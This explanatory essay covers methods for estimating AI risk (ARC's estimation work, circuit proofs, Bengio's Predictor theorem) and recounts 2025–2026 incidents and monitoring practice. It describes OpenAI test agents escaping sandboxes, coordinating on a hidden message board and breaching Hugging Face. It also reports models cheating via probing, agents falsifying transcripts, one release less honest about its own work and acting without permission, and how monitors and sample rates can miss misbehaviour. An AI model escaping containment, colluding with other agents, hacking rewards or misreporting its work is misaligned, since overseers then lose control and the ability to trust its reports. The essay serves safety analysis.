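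The researchers think they more or less understand a network with 32 weights. In one with 432, they worked out what several neurons do and used the idea to build a better network by hand. But they could not use this understanding to estimate accurately how often the trained network is right. Running it on random lists easily shows that it is right 95.3 percent of the time. ARC says that matching the efficiency of sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough. ARC's calculations therefore work better on a random network with about 330,000 weights than on a trained one with 432.

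ARC still conjectures that a calculation from structure can always do at least as well as sampling, given enough information about how the network came about. ARC's *Competing with sampling* calls this the matching sampling principle. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, the principle might also provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC researcher, describes how the group hopes to use such calculations. Developers would record the structure that forms during training, use it to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and then train the model to lower that estimate. He acknowledges that most parts of this plan are missing. ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to find structure and use it in an estimate. It also needs a mathematical description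 of real users' inputs and a definition of bad behaviour. The plan would address the right question about rare danger, but nobody can use it on a language model yet.

### Proofs based on circuits

A correct proof holds for every input in its scope, whereas an estimate can be wrong without anyone noticing. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried to prove how accurate small transformers are, using what they had learned about the models' circuits. They trained 151 models to pick the largest of several numbers and wrote 102 proof strategies, which a computer then carried out.

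The longest proof runs the model on every input and counts the correct answers, which gives its exact accuracy. This is feasible when the input is four numbers, each between 0 and 63, because there are about 17 million possible inputs. Ten such numbers give more than a billion billion, which is too many to check. At the other extreme, a one-line proof can show that the accuracy is at least zero, but that bound is useless.

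Gross and colleagues looked for ways to prove a minimum accuracy for models that pick the largest of several numbers. The models' attention heads give most weight to the largest number, and later steps copy that number to the output, so a proof can treat the two steps separately. It calculates how much attention the smaller numbers could receive in the worst case, then checks whether the model would still output the right number. This requires far fewer calculations than checking every combination of numbers. But the worst case for one step may never occur together with the worst case for the other, so the proof guarantees a lower accuracy than the model really has.

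The researchers found that shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the mechanism, and that among proofs of the same length, a more faithful account of the mechanism gave a tighter bound. This suggests a way to measure understanding, since a wrong explanation of a circuit will not produce a short proof with a tight bound.

The main obstacle was small errors that follow no pattern. A circuit analysis describes the weights only approximately, and a proof has to assume that the remaining errors combine in the worst possible way. For example, 100 errors of size 0.01 could add up to 1 in the worst case, but if they are random and independent, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.1. The gap grows with the number of errors, which is a serious problem for a network with billions of weights. This gap is also why ARC is willing to settle for estimates that treat the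 errors as random.

Even a good bound on accuracy may do little to rule out rare dangerous behaviour. A proof that a model answers at least 98 percent of queries correctly allows any behaviour on the other 2 percent. To rule out dangerous acts, the bound would have to be almost perfectly tight, and someone would have to define those acts mathematically.

### A theorem about what training produces

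All of these methods examine a particular network. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) instead try to bound the chance that a training process will produce a dangerous network. Their theorem concerns a proposed AI, which they call the Predictor, that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Yoshua Bengio, who founded the research organisation LawZero, wants to build this system.

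The Predictor's training data would record most text as something a person said. For example, the Predictor would learn that a particular engineer wrote "the bridge is safe" on a particular date, and would have to infer whether the claim was true. The goal is for its answers to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from the same data and starting assumptions. A guardrail would withhold any answer that the Predictor estimated would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a set amount.

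Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit. They sort all possible Predictors into bands with a similar training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. C is the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. The theorem says that at every stage of training

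P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

The proof is short. Training leaves the Predictor in some band, and in each band the share of dangerous Predictors is at most C × R. The overall chance is an average of these shares, so it is also at most C × R. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. With the same R and a C of one billion, the bound is 1, which is true of any probability. The theorem assumes only that C is finite, so its usefulness for safety depends on how small C and R are.

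Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small but don't prove it, and they acknowledge that nobody can calculate either directly in practice. They argue that R should be small because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 crucial messages to each of 100 users. If 1 percent of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share of Predictors that made all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000).

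This number is only an illustration that assumes the errors are independent, which the theorem does not. The assumption matters a great deal, because a Predictor that wrongly believed gradual manipulation to be harmless might make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. If 1 percent of Predictors held that belief, R would be at least 1 percent. Leveson's example of separately written programs that fail together shows the danger of multiplying small probabilities in this way.

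The case for a small C depends on what Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance. Training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world, only for how well they fit the data and one another. Training therefore does not directly favour the rare Predictors that would cause harm, and could favour them only through an accidental correlation. This design principle is sensible, but the experiments on emergent misalignment show that training can spread a harmful tendency far beyond the examples that caused it. Those experiments used deliberately bad data, which the Predictor's design is meant to handle differently, so they are a reason for caution but do not refute the argument.

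The argument also has other requirements:

- The ideal reasoner must itself be safe behind the guardrail, over a whole series of answers as well as for each one.
- Nobody must have slanted the data or starting assumptions towards a harmful result.
- People have to specify the harm well enough for the guardrail to recognise it.

The theorem measures danger by what the ideal reasoner would expect, so it does not cover hazards that the data do not reveal. It also does not cover misuse, attacks through crafted queries, or agents built around the Predictor. It does not apply to the chatbots and agents that companies sell today, because developers train these partly by rewarding them for the effects of their answers.

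Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the claim about R by sampling Predictors with a similar loss and looking for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim. If researchers found none, the support would be limited, because by the same arithmetic as for ordinary tests, 10,000 harmless Predictors from one band would show only that the dangerous share in that band is probably below 3 in 10,000. Researchers would need about 3 billion harmless Predictors to lower that limit to one in a billion.

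In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, called on AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence before they build one, as physicists had assessed the risk of igniting the atmosphere before the Trinity test. The theorem has the right form for such a calculation, but nobody has numbers to put into it. The physicists got a useful answer from deliberately pessimistic assumptions, but that approach fails here because the highest imaginable values of C and R make the bound useless.

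### Whether such a theory is impossible

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that nobody will ever have a useful theory of a neural network. He compares a network to a calculator that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If the calculator gives 120 right answers, that shows only that those 120 entries are correct. In his view, the only theory of the calculator is the table itself, and the only theory of a neural network is a list of its billions of weights. The only way to use that list is to run the network. He concludes that no one can confidently extrapolate from test cases to other uses.

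Tests can establish how common errors are, although Worden is right that testing some entries does not guarantee any other particular entry. If a tester checks 10,000 entries chosen at random and finds no mistake, the share of wrong entries is probably below 3 in 10,000. This bound holds however disorderly the table is, and it requires no theory of the device. It does require future users to choose entries in the same way as the tester, and Worden's argument is much stronger when they do not.

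A short theory can also describe one aspect of a system whose complete description is enormous, as with self-heating heaps. The random networks that Wu and colleagues studied are an even more direct counterexample. Random weights have no shorter exact description than the list of weights, yet the researchers could estimate the networks' average outputs and the chance of rare events without running them on any input. Worden's argument does rule out a short theory that predicts every output of a network whose weights have no usable structure. Whether a trained model's weights have enough structure to predict its dangerous outputs is an open research question.

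Worden thinks engineers can still make a safety case for a neural network they don't understand, if they combine it with a guardrail that they understand and that can veto everything harmful. Blocking every output would make any network safe, but a useful guardrail is harder to build because it has to predict both the physical effects of the network's outputs and how people will react to them. He argues that engineers should build the guardrail from conventional software, since another neural network would have the same problem as the first.

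Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is a more formal objection. Under the theorem, no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print a dangerous command. Someone could take any program, discard its output and make it print the command once it finishes. The checker's result would then show whether the original program ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this in every case.

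The theorem rules out a universal checker, but it still allows a proof that a particular program is safe, or a checker that is always right about a restricted class of programs. Engineers can also use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and reject every program that gets this result. The Canadian reactor shutdown system that Leveson described was simple enough for engineers to verify.

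A language model with a limit on the length of its inputs and outputs already belongs to a restricted class, because it always stops and has a finite number of possible inputs. A computer could in principle check them all, but a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^4,699 possible inputs that are 1,000 tokens long, so the obstacle is the amount of computation required. Rice's theorem is more relevant to an agent that can write programs and run them with no time limit. Operators can put such an agent back in a restricted class by limiting its time and memory, though checking it would still take far too much computation.

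The time that checking takes is a more serious barrier than Rice's theorem. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of common kinds of neural network is NP-complete, so the time needed almost certainly grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case. But they also verified several properties of networks designed to advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 neurons and five inputs, and the engineers could state exactly which advice would be wrong in each situation. Someone who wants a similar guarantee for an AI agent could try to make the part that controls dangerous actions small and precisely specified, and leave the language model outside the proof.

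Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some hidden behaviours are provably infeasible to find by inspecting a finished network. This is one reason ARC wants to watch structure form during training instead of looking for it afterwards. An outside auditor who receives only the finished weights could not do that, so developers may have to give auditors access to the training process too.

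## How developers recognised unsafe states in 2025 and 2026

In the best-documented cases of 2025 and 2026, AI developers discovered dangerous states through alerts, crashes, complaints and comparisons with earlier models, not by calculating them in advance. The most serious case came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI has published a dated record of the signs, which shows roughly what its staff knew and when.

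### Ten weeks of signs

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report date the first signs of trouble to weeks earlier, when OpenAI was training the research model behind most of the attack.

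| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left a note in a shared software service, asking other agents for a file | None reported |
| Late May | A team saw an agent using these notes as a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the July outage did not learn of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
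| 5 July | The shared service had crashed, and investigators found that someone had gained administrator's control of it | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity involving credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. On 16 July it disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, nine days after the attack began and 69 days after the first note.

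Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. More than 50 agents found the new message board within a few hours of its first message. METR did not examine the signs from May or check OpenAI's account of its own response, so the dates in the table rely largely on what OpenAI reported.

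The alert of 27 June shows that people can recognise an unsafe configuration without a theory, and before it hurts anyone outside. The staff on call correctly concluded that agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a way into the network, but advised that OpenAI did not have to stop the run. Agents had taken control of the service the day before, so this was already a failure, though a survivable one. The staff could not tell how much the sign mattered, just as OceanGate could not when its gauges registered a change in the *Titan*'s hull. A rule that required no theory, to stop first and investigate afterwards, would have helped.

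Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The failure to act resembles Chernobyl, where the people who knew about the danger did not make the decisions.

### Weights, run and configuration

Part of the danger lay in the research model's weights. OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent and to collaborate. When its researchers reviewed one of the training runs, they found that the model had increasingly cheated by probing the systems around it, and that training had rewarded this. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the rate of serious ones, such as those that shared data, had risen sharply. Monitoring only the overall rate would have missed this change. OpenAI believes the behaviour came from training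 in which agents had an official tool for working together. If so, the model learned a broader lesson than its trainers intended, as in emergent misalignment, but from acceptable examples.

The danger also depended on what happened during each run. One agent wrote that it should not cause unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted a message on a shared board telling it to go ahead, and the first agent took this as authorisation. Some agents read the same board and refused to take part.

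The configuration mattered at least as much. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these were probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. Agents also joined the board more often when OpenAI let them reason for longer. In hindsight, task difficulty and reasoning time look like control parameters. OpenAI could have deliberately varied both to look for the point where agents began to leave their tasks, even without understanding the models' internal structure.

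After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the standing instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. These were OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, but the effect is large enough that any estimate of the danger should account for it.

A good theory of the network might have predicted that this training would produce agents that share information wherever they can. But it could not have predicted the attack from the weights alone, because the attack also required unsolvable test questions, unknown flaws in the shared software and a decision to run the test without the usual safeguards.

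### Other cases, late and early

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said that its models had also broken into real systems during tests, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anadolu Agency reported that the models had breached three organisations because the tests were misconfigured. A map of every neuron in those models would not have shown that the test environment was connected to the outside world. Anthropic announced the incidents on 30 July, but they dated back to April. An agent's access to a Medicare portal on 18 June also came to light only in August.

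In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o whose weights made it dangerously sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The week after the release, OpenAI said that its standard tests had looked good and that users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It finished the release on 25 April and began to withdraw the update on 28 April, after users complained.

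Examining the model's internals might have helped here. A few months later, Chen and colleagues built persona vectors for traits including sycophancy, which a developer could use to compare a model's activations before and after an update. But the developer would first have had to decide that sycophancy was worth measuring, and an ordinary test might then have caught the problem too.

Limited use sometimes reveals failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff access to a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing tests did not cover. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before it restored limited access. Supporters of gradual experience expect developers to learn this way, and it worked here because the failures were small enough to learn from.

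OpenAI caught GPT-6.1 Astra earlier still, scrapping its planned release in September 2026 after internal tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model was less honest than its predecessor in telling users what it had and had not done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base model, so it presumably thinks the fault arose after the base model was trained.

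Developers can compare a new model with the previous one without a theory or an absolute scale of danger. But the comparison can reveal only a decline in something they already measure, and it becomes less reliable if the newer model is better at recognising tests.

The quickest detection came on 20 September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training of its most advanced models for 11 days.

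| Case | Sign | Who noticed | When | Where the danger lay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Complaints about flattery | Users | After release; withdrawal began in 3 days | Weights |
| Anthropic's tests, from April 2026 | Evidence of breaches | Anthropic | After the breaches; up to 3 months or more | Mainly configuration |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Intrusion; later, an alert at OpenAI | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | After harm; OpenAI took 9 days | All three |
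| Long-task model, by July 2026 | New failures in limited use | OpenAI | Before wider use | Weights and permissions |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Worse test results than its predecessor | OpenAI | Before release | Mainly weights |
| Escape on 20 September 2026 | Automatic alert | OpenAI's monitors | After the escape; 15 minutes | Weights and configuration |

These cases include only dangers that someone found and made public, so they are not a representative sample. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the worst, including how training produced the behaviour. The Comet inquiry investigated metal fatigue in much the same way. Without such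 a log, nobody can work out what share of dangerous states developers catch in time.

### Capability thresholds

Developers cannot calculate where danger begins, so they choose levels of ability at which they must add safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open unprecedented ones. The company applies these levels to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Other leading companies have comparable policies. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these policies set conditions for halting development if safeguards are inadequate.

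A chain reaction changes physically when k passes 1. When a model reaches the High capability threshold, its developer takes on new obligations, but nothing inside the model needs to have changed. Capability thresholds also measure what a model can do much more than what it tends to do, so GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty would not have moved it from one level to the other.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach Critical capability in cybersecurity, the upper threshold in its policy. The company reached this conclusion on 7 August 2026, before releasing Astra, and tightened its safeguards in response. The policy worked in that respect, but a separate research model had carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face four weeks earlier.

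OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had a gap here. Under the framework, a model with High capability must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, but only a model with Critical capability must also have them during development. The agents in July were taking an internal test, and OpenAI had switched off several safeguards so that the test would show their full ability, which helped to create the danger being measured. Fermi's measurements did not add to the danger in this way, because leaving a foil in his pile overnight did not make the pile more reactive. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August.

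OpenAI has since proposed a numerical limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, describes a plan for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time their models were about to pass a limit. OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity is another way of expressing the average loss, L:

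perplexity = e^L

In the earlier scaling-law example, the loss fell from 3.00 to 2.12 as compute grew a thousandfold. The perplexity would fall from 20 to about 8.3, so the larger model would be about as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens. If the limit were a perplexity of 8, its developers could calculate before training that the model would stay just above it.

This would give AI developers a measurable state, a threshold and a margin, three of the five parts that Fermi had. But nobody has shown that a particular danger begins at a particular perplexity, and perplexity, like the average loss, hides rare dangers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and do not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify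 them. A perplexity limit could still help developers decide when to stop and investigate, as long as nobody treats it as the point where danger starts.

### Reading what models write

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act, so developers can monitor it as well as the actions. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes using a second model to check this reasoning for signs of cheating. The method worked well because plans to cheat often appeared openly in the chain of thought. But when researchers trained a model not to produce such thoughts, most of the cheating continued and the plans no longer appeared. This result supports Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect something similar if developers retrain models until alarms stop.

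The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still very open about what they were doing, which one of them called "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of many models in training, but not the reasoning of the models taking this test. In August it estimated that the monitors it was using by then would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

In October OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its expanded system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the point when the agents first left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account, notes that nobody has published an independent check of this result. OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, so the replay was an easy test. The escape on 20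 September is better evidence, because the monitors detected it as it happened.

The expanded system first probes the model's activations, then passes anything suspicious to a model that reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. Further AI investigators can examine the whole record before alerting a person. Developers thus already use a model's internals to screen for suspicious activity, but this screening doesn't rely on a theory of when a model will become dangerous.

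OpenAI is still studying whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the next layer a random 5 percent of the activity they do not flag. Suppose the probes always miss a new kind of misbehaviour, the next layer always detects it, and each instance is sampled independently. The system then has a 51 percent chance of catching at least one of 14 instances and a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of 59. Sampling would therefore soon catch misbehaviour repeated by hundreds of agents, but would probably miss a single harmful act.

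The speed of detection and response matters as much as the sensitivity of detection. In July the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code on one of Hugging Face's machines to having administrator control across several groups of machines. OpenAI now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Staff should then pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of the order. These responses would have been fast enough in July, but like Fermi's safety rods, they protect only against a process slower than the response. Nobody has a formula for how fast the next generation of agents will work.

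Monitoring also appears to be getting harder. OpenAI says this happens as models become more capable, so it wants the conditions for passing its first proposed limit to focus on whether developers can still monitor a model. It recommends hiding a model's written reasoning from the automated graders used in training, so that the model does not learn to write reasoning just to get a higher score.

Records can be unreliable as well. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts at falsification it observed affected the logs its monitors read. The two statements are hard to reconcile without knowing which records each group examined, but both are reasons to keep a copy of the records that agents cannot alter.

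If a safeguard weakens as models improve, developers need to know which models it works on. They can measure how well monitoring works on their current model, and OpenAI does so during training and before release. But developers cannot yet calculate how capable a model can become before its written reasoning no longer shows its planned actions.

### Safety cases for reactors and models

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to industries where failures can kill. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release. Unlike a list of tests, a safety case must connect each result to the claim it supports, which makes missing steps easier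 to see.

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, under which it eventually wants large training runs to need a safety case to continue. According to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the measures include removing tasks that reward cheating, limiting how often a model may recognise that it is in a test, letting strong models attack the sandboxes to find weaknesses, and keeping records that nobody can alter. Monitors would automatically pause a run before it led to harm. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Mowshowitz was not sure the plan would be enough, but thought it would be far better than existing practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

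By November OpenAI was using safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and from internal use to the public.

Unlike AI developers, reactor engineers have a theory that lets them use measurements to predict what would happen in conditions that nobody wants to test. To check a claim that a reactor can always shut down before a surge destroys it, they list the faults that could add reactivity, calculate how much each could add and how quickly, and compare this with what the rods can remove. The RBMK's designers could have made this comparison. The fast shutdown system they added after Chernobyl removes more than 2β in under 2.5 seconds, so a fault that could add 3β in one second would refute the claim on paper.

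For a model, the corresponding claim might be that no agent in a training run will cause serious harm outside the company. Supporting that claim would take evidence that the sandbox will hold and that, if it fails, monitors will notice and staff will stop the run in time. The monitors caught one real escape in September, which is encouraging, but a single detection is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with monitors that catch only 5 percent of escapes. OpenAI would need 29 consecutive detections to show that they catch at least 90 percent. It could stage the escapes, but they would have to resemble real ones more closely than de Havilland's test of the Comet resembled flight.

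The steps' failures must also be independent, but in July they were not. The decision to measure the models' full ability removed some of their usual restraints, and the monitors that might have caught the models were also not running.

Another round of training may invalidate a model's safety case, whereas a reactor's physics stays the same from year to year. A reactor's safety case can still be wrong, as Chernobyl showed, but a regulator usually judges it. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may review the company's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

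The strongest part of a model's safety case at present concerns the environment the model runs in. OpenAI now thinks developers should train their most advanced models without live internet access, and engineers can check a network connection without understanding the model. But a model that works for the public needs access to files, websites and other people's systems. OpenAI says it therefore shifts from relying mainly on sandboxes and monitoring during training to relying more on alignment as models approach release. The safety case then depends more on the model's internals at the stage when the model has the most opportunity to do harm.
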